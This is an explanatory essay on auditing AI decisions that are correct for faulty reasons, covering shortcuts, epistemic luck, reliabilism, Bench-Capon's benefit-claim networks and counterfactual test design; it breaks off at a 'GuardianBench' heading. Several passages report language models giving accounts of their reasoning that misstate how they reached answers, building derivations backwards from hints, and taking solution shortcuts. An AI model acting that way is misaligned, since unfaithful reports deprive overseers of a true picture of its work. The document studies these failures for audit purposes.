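# Auditing AI decisions that are right for faulty reasons

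## What it means to be right for faulty reasons

An AI system is right for faulty reasons when its decision is correct but whatever produced the decision does not support it. Similarly, a pupil can get a sum right because two mistakes cancel out. Developers usually judge a system by its error rate, the share of its decisions that differ from a reference answer. By this measure, every correct decision is a success, however the system reached it. An audit for faulty reasons therefore has to examine the correct decisions too and find out what each was based on.

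Two invented cases show the problem. In the first, a welfare office uses software to screen claims for a housing benefit. One applicant earns more than the legal limit, so the office has to refuse the claim, and the software recommends refusal. But the software never compared the income with the limit. It gave the claim a low score because most past claims from the applicant's postcode had failed. In the second case, a pedestrian in dark clothing has stepped off the curb as a self-driving car approaches. The car's software does not detect the pedestrian, but it classifies a tree's shadow across the lane as an obstacle and brakes. The car stops two meters short of the pedestrian.

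Neither event would count as an error. A decision's result can be right or wrong, and its basis can be sound or faulty. This gives four possibilities, shown here for the benefits tool.

| | Sound basis | Faulty basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | Refuses an ineligible claim because the income is over the limit | Refuses an ineligible claim because of the postcode |
| **Wrong decision** | Refuses an eligible claim because an employer reported the wrong income | Refuses an eligible claim because of the postcode |

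Counting the cases in the top right cell, where the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, requires grading the answer and the reasoning separately, which is slow. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, did this for 237 solutions to hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found 130 solutions with a correct answer and no error, 24 with a correct answer and a false step in the working, and 83 with a wrong answer. So about one in six correct answers (24 of 154) came with flawed working. That fraction is uncertain, because two independent rounds of grading agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

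The bottom left cell was empty in that study because all 83 wrong answers came with a false step. That is to be expected when the question supplies every fact the solver needs. But a benefits office works from records that may be false, so it can reach a wrong decision even if it reasons correctly from them.

### What produced the decision, and what the system wrote about it

The physicists graded what the models had written, not what made the models give those answers. The *operative basis* of a decision is the set of inputs and steps that actually produced it. The *stated reasoning* is the text a system gives as its reasons, such as the chain of thought that many language models write before an answer. Either can be faulty while the other is sound.

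Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that had a sound basis for its answer but gave an inaccurate account of it. Researchers at the company traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

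Sometimes the written steps contain a mistake but the answer is still correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this silent error correction, since some computation outside the text must have made up for the mistake. It adds that in multi-step math problems the model is often drawing on memorized knowledge. The answer then comes from recall, and whether that is good enough depends on the task.

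Faulty reasoning is harder to spot when the answer is correct. Anthropic found that when Claude was given a hint about the answer to a difficult calculation, it sometimes worked backwards, looking for intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. If the hint is correct, the reader sees a tidy derivation and a correct answer, with no sign that the answer came from the hint.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tried to measure how often good actions and good explanations fail to occur together. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 tuned ten small benchmark programs to run faster. Each round, it read hardware measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was slowing the program, chose one of 12 compiler settings and saw the result. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time, but only 41% of its hypotheses matched what the measurements then showed.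 On one program, the model proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori calls correct actions with incorrect explanations "Type A". When the model tuned the training of a small neural network, where the relevant quantities are directly visible, its explanations matched more often (90%) than its actions succeeded (60%).

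The method credits an explanation whenever the predicted measurement changes in the predicted direction, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori allows for an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points in the figures. In a side experiment that varied how much history the model received, average action success was no higher than 33%, so the 72% may be specific to one set-up.

A wrong explanation gives an auditor reason to look further, but it does not settle whether the decision itself had a faulty basis. Chacón Sartori treats Type A as success by luck because the *basing relation* is missing. A person knows something only if they believe it because of their evidence, so a student who ignores the teacher's explanation and still gives the right answer does not know it. But he also describes a craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel and cannot say why, and nobody would call that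 craftsman lucky. By his own account, the model's actions worked because training had given it decades of effective compiler lore, and a rule of thumb that usually works is a fairly good basis for a decision.

### Kinds of faulty basis

A basis is faulty if it does not support the decision, or if the decision-maker was not allowed to use it. Most examples involve a shortcut, a skipped condition, a forbidden ground or a lucky guess.

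A *shortcut* is a feature or method that yields correct answers on the test data without doing what the task requires. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) discusses a well-known example, a model that detected Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The model had learned from two collections of images, one of infected patients and one of uninfected patients. Part of its success came from telling the collections apart, using details such as the amount of empty space above a patient's shoulders. Image classifiers can likewise recognize gulls by the water behind them.

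With a *skipped condition*, the system decides without checking something the task requires it to check. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes models that silently drop a constraint from a science problem and solve the simpler problem that remains. The answer is still right when the dropped constraint would not have changed it. The benefits tool skipped the income limit in the same way.

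A *forbidden ground* is a consideration that the decision-maker may not use, however well it predicts. The usual examples are race, gender, and features that can stand in for them, such as postcode. A faulty reason can be of more than one kind. The postcode in the invented case is a shortcut, and it would also be a forbidden ground wherever the law prohibits its use.

In a *lucky guess*, only coincidence connects the basis for the decision to the truth. One model that Ren and colleagues examined wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate answer. Errors that cancel out also count as lucky guesses, as does the case of the shadow on the road.

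A method can be unfamiliar without being faulty. Ren and colleagues define a "solution hack" as a correct answer reached by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. Departing from the reference solution does not make a solution a hack, and the same technique can be legitimate or not depending on its role. For example, a model can legitimately try out candidate answers if they cover every possibility, but it is a hack to recall one candidate, check that it fits some of the conditions and never rule out other candidates.

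Their definition is designed for exams, however, and it also covers some well-supported answers. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem called for a number-theoretic derivation. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer. The search is a shortcut if the purpose is to test whether the model has mastered number theory, but it is a sound method if someone just needs the six primes. An auditor therefore has to decide what the task requires before calling the basis for an answer faulty.

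Mathematics also supplied a case of an unexpected method that proved correct. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that grid-like arrangements were close to the best possible. The model's proof showed that other arrangements give more such pairs, using advanced tools from algebraic number theory that hardly anyone had expected to bear on the question. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified and somewhat more general version. A reviewer who rejected arguments because their methods were unexpected would have rejected this correct one.

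### Safety risk and ethical risk

The shadow and the postcode are troubling for different reasons. Braking because of a shadow carries a *safety risk*, since the car will fail to brake in other cases, such as on an overcast day, and hit the pedestrian. That danger was also present on the sunny day, but the good outcome hid it, which is why safety engineers study near misses. Refusing an applicant because of their postcode carries an *ethical risk*, since it wrongs them even though the result is right. Although the applicant was not entitled to the money, they were entitled to be judged on their own circumstances, and were judged on their neighbors' record instead. Vandenburgh argues more generally that people can reasonably object when an algorithm uses the wrong features to decide about them.

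Often both risks are present. A tool that refuses applicants by postcode will sooner or later refuse someone who qualifies. But if postcode matched eligibility perfectly, now and in future, the safety risk would disappear while the applicant's complaint about the reason for refusal remained. Testing for correct results could not answer that complaint.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models between moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Ethics benchmarks typically measure performance. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers there and at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for instance if hospitals used it to help allocate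 organ transplants. On that view, a model that produces its outputs for good reasons also poses less of a safety risk.

It is difficult to settle who should decide which reasons are appropriate. Existing tests of competence mostly compare a model's judgments with those of humans, such as ethicists, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* objects that this standard does not carry over to people with different values. The question is easier where a statute lists the permitted grounds for a decision, as it would for a housing benefit.

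### Epistemic luck

Philosophers call being right by accident *epistemic luck*. Most of them held that knowledge is justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples. *Epistemic Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells both. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has just sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet nearly everyone agrees that he does not know it.

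A decision can depend on lucky evidence and still be right for good reasons. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller recognizes the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get the evidence but, given that evidence, was not lucky to be right. The same is true of a car that glimpses a pedestrian through a gap between parked vans and brakes. The car that braked for a shadow, like Smith, was lucky to be right.

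One popular way to rule out the harmful sort is the *safety condition*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in close situations where the person still holds it. The strong version requires it to be true in all the closest such situations, and the weak version in the overwhelming majority. A stopped clock showing 8:14 gives a true belief at 8:14, but the belief is unsafe because a minute later the clock would give the same belief and it would be false.

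Vandenburgh applies the condition to machine learning. He argues that trusting a model means treating its output as enough for belief without further inquiry, which is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct. Knowledge requires the right reasons and robustness to nearby changes, so a reliable model may still not deserve trust. He compares this to a hypothetical lawsuit over a bus crash, which has the same structure as the postcode refusal. One company is the likely culprit because it runs 80% of the buses in town, but a court should not hold it liable on that figure alone.

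His opponents, the reliabilists, reply that odd features matter only insofar as they lower a model's accuracy in real use. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contains a similar disagreement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that "you want the right answer for the right reason" in order to trust these systems, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what they can do. Bubeck's position is strongest where someone can verify each result separately, as with a mathematical proof. A caseworker who has to redo the whole assessment to check the benefits tool gains little from using it, and without that check she has to judge the result largely by what the tool based it on.

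Vandenburgh concedes that using an irrelevant feature need not make a prediction unsafe. Suppose a model must report *x*, given two inputs *x* and *y* that are each 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The irrelevant *y* can affect *z*, so a tool that highlights influential inputs could reasonably flag it. But *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, so the model is always right. An irrelevant feature is evidence of a problem, and the next step is to check whether changing it can ever make the decision wrong.

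The safety condition is also incomplete for an auditor. It considers only situations in which the system gives the same output, so it covers the car braking for a shadow on an empty road but not the car failing to brake for a pedestrian when there is no shadow. An audit has to test for both errors.

What counts as a nearby situation also depends on where people use the model. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital where patients almost never have SARS. If the same model is used in a hospital where SARS is common, even its correct diagnoses become unsafe, because each of those patients could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

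## Why a low error rate can hide a faulty basis

The Covid detector's error rate in the first hospital gives no warning of its failures in the second. The reason is simple arithmetic. Each correct decision has either a sound or a faulty basis, so

accuracy = *S* + *F*,

where *S* is the share of all decisions that are correct on a sound basis and *F* is the share that are correct on a faulty one. The *faulty share* is the proportion of correct decisions that rest on a faulty basis, or *F* / (*S* + *F*). A tester who compares decisions with reference answers learns the sum and nothing about how it divides. If a system gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, all 990 decisions may have a sound basis, or none of them, or any number in between. The faulty share can be anything from 0 to 100%.

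A more accurate system can be right for good reasons less often than a less accurate one. If a system is 99% accurate but 10% of its correct decisions have a faulty basis, it decides about 89% of cases correctly on a sound basis. A system that is 95% accurate and has no faulty bases does so in 95% of cases.

To separate *S* from *F*, someone has to examine the correct decisions, and the result depends on what they count as faulty. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 correct answers came with a false step. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these 24 by how the false step related to the answer. In eight solutions, the model made the mistake while exploring or repaired it before concluding. In seven, the mistake concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in numbers or algebra that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The written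 work was therefore faulty in about 16% of the correct answers if any false step counts, or about 1% if only the lack of a valid argument does. None of the 24 mistakes showed in the final answer, so a checker could not have found them by comparing it with the reference answer. Derivation-adjusted accuracy, which credits an answer only if the written derivation also holds up, is meant to estimate *S* directly.

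### When the shortcut and the rule disagree

Let *r* be the proper rule for a task and *s* a shortcut that a system follows instead. If the reference answers follow *r*, the system makes an error exactly when *s* and *r* give different answers. For a case *X* drawn at random from the cases tested,

error rate = P(*s*(*X*) ≠ *r*(*X*)).

Suppose the welfare office tests its postcode tool on 1,000 past claims, and the postcode and the income limit lead to different decisions in only 10 of them. The tool is 99% accurate. Then a large employer closes, and people in prosperous postcodes start to claim. The postcode and the income limit now lead to different decisions in 200 of every 1,000 claims, so accuracy drops to 80%, although the software has not changed. The faulty share was 100% throughout, because the tool decided every claim by postcode.

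High accuracy does rule out some shortcuts. A tool that went by the first letter of the applicant's surname could not score 99%. But the score cannot distinguish the rule from a shortcut that nearly always agrees with it on the tested cases, and training favors such shortcuts because it rewards agreement with the reference answers. Small tests are even less informative. If the shortcut and the rule disagree on 1% of cases, a random test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement at all. (Rare cases cause the same trouble for anyone who wants to prove a car safe by counting miles.)

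A system's score can also rise because the test changed. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested seven language models, all now old, on puzzles about witnesses. The models had to believe a witness unless there was testimony that the witness was lying. In one puzzle, Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Nobody says that Bob is lying, so the models should not believe Alice. GPT-4o got this wrong when Alice's statement came first and right when it came last. Its explanations suggested that it tended to assume the first statement it read was true.

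Across 2,540 puzzles of this branching kind, shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 75%. The correct answer was "no" in 91% of the puzzles, and the model answered "yes" less often after the shuffle. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 91% without reading the puzzles, more than the 87% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the unshuffled ones.

Steging and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient to correct for such lopsided tests. It combines the counts of right and wrong "yes" answers and right and wrong "no" answers. On their scale it runs from −100 to 100, with guessing at about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49. The coefficient reveals when a system gains accuracy by favoring the more common answer, but it can't detect a shortcut that gives the same answers as the rule on the tested puzzles.

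### The welfare-benefit experiment

With most real systems, nobody knows both the full rule and what the system learned instead. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, got around this by inventing the rule. He trained small neural networks to decide claims for a fictional benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

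1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They have paid four of their last five contributions.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or farther away than that if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve inputs described these facts, and another 52 carried noise. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. It made each ineligible case fail a chosen condition, using each condition equally often, and set the other facts at random. Most ineligible cases therefore failed several conditions. On 2,000 new cases of the same kind, Bench-Capon's three networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25%.

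He then tested whether the networks had learned the age condition. He gave them claimants who met every other condition and varied the age from 0 to 100, for men and for women. In two of the networks, neither age nor sex made any difference, and even very young claimants qualified. The third network, which had the lowest score of the three, did respond to age, but it accepted people far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. The sixth condition, on distance and type of patient, had no effect in any of the networks.

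The networks could do without two conditions because an ineligible claimant rarely failed only one. Suppose a network checks *k* of the six conditions, and a case has an even chance of failing each condition that it was not built to fail. The network wrongly accepts an ineligible case only if two things are true: the case was built to fail one of the 6 − *k* unchecked conditions, and it happens to pass all *k* checked ones. There are 200 ineligible cases for each condition, so the expected number of wrong acceptances is

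200 × (6 − *k*) × (1/2)^*k*.

| Conditions checked | Wrong acceptances among 1,200 ineligible cases | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases | Accuracy if every ineligible case fails only one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Checking four conditions leaves 25 errors in 2,400 cases. Bench-Capon gives this as 98.95% accuracy, very close to what his networks achieved. If anything, the assumption of even chances was cautious, because it implies that an ineligible claimant fails 3.5 conditions on average, and the average in data of this kind was 4.1.

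Bench-Capon also ran a harder test, shown in the last column of the table, in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The networks scored between 72% and 77%. That is below the 83% that four perfectly learned conditions would give, so the networks had probably learned some of those four imperfectly as well.

He then retrained the networks on cases that failed only one condition. The simplest network, with a single layer of units between input and output, again scored 99.25% on the ordinary test, but its score on the harder test rose from 72.25% to 97.91%. A network that ignored two conditions and one that used all six had therefore scored the same on the ordinary test. Even the retrained network was imprecise, since it accepted women from about age 45 and men from about 50. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

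Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They also turned Bench-Capon's probes into two scored tests. In one, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so age and sex alone decide the claim. In the other, distance and type of patient decide it. The single-layer network scored 98.97% on the ordinary test, 72.39% on a test where ineligible cases failed only one condition, 52.14% on age and sex, and 50.05% on distance and type of patient, where accepting everybody would have scored 50%.

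They then varied the amount and the design of the training data. The table gives rounded scores for the smaller networks.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Fail-on-one test | Age and sex | Distance and patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 fail-on-one cases | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 fail-on-one cases | 99.6% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

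Twenty times as much ordinary data helped a little. A small set of well-designed cases helped far more, although it lowered the score on the ordinary test. A developer choosing between the networks in the second and third rows by their ordinary error rate would have picked the one with the worse basis. Similar networks learned both conditions almost perfectly in a simplified version with only two conditions and no noise, so the networks could represent them.

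Real claims may be more like the fail-on-one cases. Bench-Capon suggests that people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply for it, so those who fail will tend to miss one or two conditions narrowly. But this assumes that claimants know the conditions, and he does not consider the argument conclusive. If an office tests its software on the general population and then uses it on people who have already checked the conditions in a leaflet, its accuracy could fall from 99% to something like 72%.

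### A condition that rarely decides a case

Steging and colleagues also used a real law, the Dutch civil code's rule that a person who causes damage by a wrongful act may have a duty to repair it. One requirement is that the act is *imputable* to the person, meaning that they are answerable for it. The researchers described each case by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and there is a duty to repair in 112 of them.

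Networks trained on every possible case made almost no mistakes, though the researchers point out that a lookup table would then do as well. They also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, and these still scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test. The researchers then tested the networks on 128 cases that met every other requirement, so the correct outcome depended only on imputability. The networks were right whenever the act was imputable, but when it was not, their average output was 0.875, where 0 was correct and 1 meant a duty to repair. Steging and colleagues read this as a wrong decision in 87.5% of such cases and conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

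The disagreement formula explains how the networks could score so well. Any one of three grounds makes an act imputable, so the requirement fails in only one of the eight combinations of those grounds. As a result, imputability is the only unmet requirement in just 16 of the 1,024 possible cases, and a network that never checked it would be wrong only in those 16. They are among the 912 cases with no duty to repair, which supply half of the ordinary test, so they make up less than 1% of that test and the network would score about 99.1%. It would score 87.5% on the 128-case test and zero on the 16 cases alone.

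The published figures do not fully agree. The paper also gives an accuracy of 91 to 94% on the imputability test, which would mean that the networks got between half and three quarters of the 16 cases wrong. In *Responsible AI*, slides for a later talk, Steging (2022) reports a Matthews correlation of only 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a test with this balance of answers, which fits the higher failure rate. On any of these figures, a score of 98% or more hid the fact that the networks often failed to apply a requirement.

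From these experiments Steging and colleagues derive a method with three steps:

1. Measure the system's accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one element of the proper reasoning.
3. Compare the system's output on those sets with what the rule requires.

They liken this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. The method uses only a system's outputs, so it applies to any kind of model. But it requires people who know the rule, and the paper leaves open how they should construct the test sets. Bench-Capon had already noticed this dependence on prior knowledge. Without that knowledge, he could not have known that the four conditions were only part of the rule. Steging's advice is to "test what you do know" when nobody can write down the full rule, as in predicting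 court outcomes.

These networks show that a system can score high on an ordinary test while ignoring a condition, provided that the condition seldom decides a case by itself. This is a logical point, so it holds for a system of any size. The networks' scores don't estimate how often a current AI system misses a legal condition, because all the networks were tiny and learned from generated data.

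### Is reliability enough?

Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, can accept all of this. They would say that Bench-Capon's networks were unreliable and that his harder test proved it. On this view, the remedy is to measure errors better, and once a process has passed, nobody needs to examine its reasons.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, reject the reliabilist view that only track records matter in deciding which judgment is better justified, but they first present the case for it. Suppose an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a medical AI judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 such judgments, and the AI in 990. A reliabilist would therefore consider the AI's answer better justified. This is hard to dismiss, because if the patient resembles the 1,000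 earlier patients, preferring the oncologist's more intelligible reasons would lead to more wrong treatments.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) applies the view to lucky successes. If a random fault in a computation happens to produce a true output, Durán does not count that as an error, and he calls the question of whether the process was faulty "largely irrelevant". But he does not think that accuracy alone establishes reliability. One of his examples is a neural network trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, which was about 95% accurate. The score came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test images, and the system included no concept or theory of criminality. Durán says that accuracy was the wrong indicator of reliability here, and that a better one would draw on social, economic or psychological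 theories of crime. That brings him close to asking whether the system had the right reasons.

A record of 990 in 1,000 also applies only to a particular set of cases. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which cases should count. They cannot be all possible inputs, because almost every machine-learning system would then count as unreliable. He cites an image model that recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, labeling a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. They cannot be all past cases either. Fraud detectors used to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but this stopped being a good sign of fraud when the pandemic changed what people bought.

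A range can also be too narrow. Someone who multiplies two positive whole numbers by adding them is right about 2 × 2 and wrong about every other pair. If 2 × 2 were the only case that counted, their method would be perfectly reliable. Buijsman concludes that one has to choose the range without looking at where the process succeeds. He proposes judging a particular output over cases with similar inputs and similar content. For a program that reports a hammer in a photograph, the relevant cases are similar photographs that contain a hammer or in which the program reports one.

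This proposal catches some decisions that are right for faulty reasons. For example, one of Bench-Capon's networks correctly refuses a 30-year-old claimant with £4,000 in capital because of the capital. If the capital falls to £2,000 and nothing else changes, the claimant is still too young, but a network that disregards age now accepts the claim. This error falls within the range of similar cases, but it barely changes the average over the whole test set.

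Buijsman also requires the reliability to be non-accidental. He leaves a full account of this for future work, but for now suggests that training makes a system's reliability non-accidental, much as natural selection does for an animal's perception. This suggestion may be too lenient on shortcuts. Training also led the networks to disregard age, and it was no accident that this worked on ordinary cases. Separating a useful regularity from a shortcut requires some explanation of why the system gets its answers right, which reliabilists had hoped to avoid giving.

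Rathkopf and Heinrichs object to relying on the error count. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man named Roger labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, most people would doubt that Roger had ever known what he was looking at, even though his error rate had barely changed. Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a *strange error* as one that people would consider radically wrong, caused by a change in the input that they would not notice or would think irrelevant. Counting a human expert's mistakes gives us most of the information we need because we know roughly what kinds of mistakes experts make. We don't know this for a machine-learning model, so the count leaves out how bad its next mistake may be.

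Strange errors bear on correct decisions only indirectly, as evidence that the system was not using the features people assumed. This evidence is sometimes unavailable because, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede, a yes-or-no judgment may leave no room for a radical mistake. A benefits tool that can only grant or refuse, for example, cannot give a bizarre answer. They also discuss Humphreys's suggestion of accepting only models whose outputs never stray beyond a set distance from the truth. No finite test can prove that a model meets this limit, and enforcing it could mean replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one.

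Durán replies that a system should not automatically lose its standing over one terrible mistake. If the same mistake recurs when someone reruns the system under similar conditions, the fault is systematic and needs a diagnosis. If not, the mistake may have been bad luck. This is sensible advice for handling errors, but it does not help find a faulty basis that has yet to cause an error.

### What error rates for subgroups can and cannot repair

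The reliabilist is right that better error testing would find many faulty bases. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates in different groups of cases, so a low rate in a large group can hide a high rate in a small one. Buijsman describes software that classified gender from photographs of faces with about 99% accuracy for white men and 65.3% for the group with the lowest accuracy. If 90% of the faces tested had been from the first group and 10% from the second, overall accuracy would have been 95.6%. Auditors who calculate accuracy separately for each group can see the problem immediately.

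Separate error rates for groups of cases reveal a faulty basis only if the tester picks the right groups. Bench-Capon's fail-on-one test worked because he knew the legal conditions and could group the cases by them. If he had only split his ordinary test by sex, he would have found nothing. About 1% of all the decisions were wrong, so with equal numbers of men and women, neither group could have had an error rate much above 2%. Groups also get smaller quickly as their number grows. Six conditions that a claimant can pass or fail make 64 combinations, which leaves about 16 cases for each in a test of 1,000. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 44% chance of deciding 16 cases without a mistake.

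A tool can base decisions on a forbidden ground without raising the error rate for any group. Suppose a benefits tool refuses everyone whose income is over the limit and also refuses every foreign national. If all the foreign nationals who apply are over the limit, the tool's error rate is zero for them, for citizens and for every other group of real applicants. Testing the tool on an invented foreign applicant whose income is under the limit would reveal the fault.

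Even tests with invented applicants cannot reveal a faulty basis when the forbidden ground can never change the result. In Vandenburgh's example, the irrelevant input *y* enters the calculation but cannot alter the answer. If *y* stands for nationality, then *s*(*X*) = *r*(*X*) for every possible case, and the error rate is zero in any population. A reliabilist would see nothing to fix, but the ethical complaint would remain. An auditor would have to examine the calculation to find out whether the tool used nationality, because the decisions are the same either way.

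## Test cases built to separate good reasons from bad

Since an ordinary test can miss a shortcut, an auditor can build cases on which the shortcut and the proper rule disagree:

1. Write down the proper rule and the shortcut that the system may be following.
2. Build cases in which the rule and the shortcut give different answers, usually by changing one fact in an existing case.
3. Run the system on the original case and the changed one.
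4. Count a success only if the system gets both right.

A *counterfactual test* consists of changing one element of a case and checking whether the decision changes as it should. Bench-Capon's probes of the age condition in the welfare-benefit experiment were counterfactual tests, although he did not score them in pairs.

### Scoring pairs

Suppose the income limit for the housing benefit is £20,000 a year. An auditor makes two copies of a claim that differ only in income, with £19,000 in the first and £21,000 in the second. The office should grant the first and refuse the second. With 100 such pairs, there are 200 decisions to mark.

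| How the tool decides | Single claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50% | 0% |
| Goes by postcode | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | about 50% | about 25% |
| Compares income with the limit | 100% | 100% |

A tool that approves everything gets 100 of the 200 claims right but none of the pairs, because it gives the same answer to two claims that need opposite ones. The postcode tool fails the same way, since both copies have the same postcode.

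Separate scores for eligible and ineligible claims would also expose a tool that approves everything, since it would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other. Scoring by pair adds more information when both scores are in the middle range. A tool that is right about 70% of the eligible claims and 70% of the ineligible ones could be right about both claims in anywhere from 40% to 70% of the pairs.

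A pair can also consist of two questions. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of asking whether Marsilea or Brabejum, two genera of plants, has more species, and then asking which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" can answer the first question correctly, but that association does not help it answer the second.

### What different tests can prove

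A counterfactual test edits a case in a way that either should or should not change the answer. The original and edited cases form a *minimal pair*, meaning that they differ in only one respect. In *ablation*, an auditor removes a whole input, such as an image or part of a tribunal's text, either when testing a finished system or before training a new one.

| Test | Warning sign | What the warning sign proves | What a clean result leaves open |
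|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that should change the answer | The answer stays the same | The system did not apply the changed fact properly in this case | The system may have reacted to something else in the edit |
| Edit that should not change the answer | The answer changes | The edited feature influenced this decision | The system may also ignore facts that matter |
| Ablation at test time | Accuracy survives | The system can get these answers without the input | The system may rely on the wrong part of the input |
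| Ablation before training | A new model still learns to answer | The remaining data contain a usable cue | A cue may be spread over several inputs |

Many language models give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to run each case several times before concluding that an edit changed the answer.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes how to edit test items so that the correct answer changes. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew it well made small changes to existing test items, typically taking one to three minutes per item. The paper advises listing the abilities to test in advance. It also advises against choosing edits by watching a model fail, because the items would then reflect that model's quirks.

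The ten systems tested were strong for 2020, but all did worse on the edited items. On a reading test that involves numbers, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the system answered every item correctly in only 39% of the sets. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drops, because on four of the datasets people lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, while the systems lost between 4.6 and 15.2.

One of the systems was a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words from "with" onward describe the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such sets, although the same parser design had scored 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what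 followed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) uses the term "invariance test" for an edit that should not change the answer. For example, an auditor could swap the postcode on a claim and check that the recommendation stays the same. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct recommendation, so the test works on real claims that nobody has assessed yet. If the swap turns a grant into a refusal, the decision depended partly on the postcode. But a tool that approves everything passes every invariance test, so an audit also needs edits that should change the answer.

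### GuardianBench

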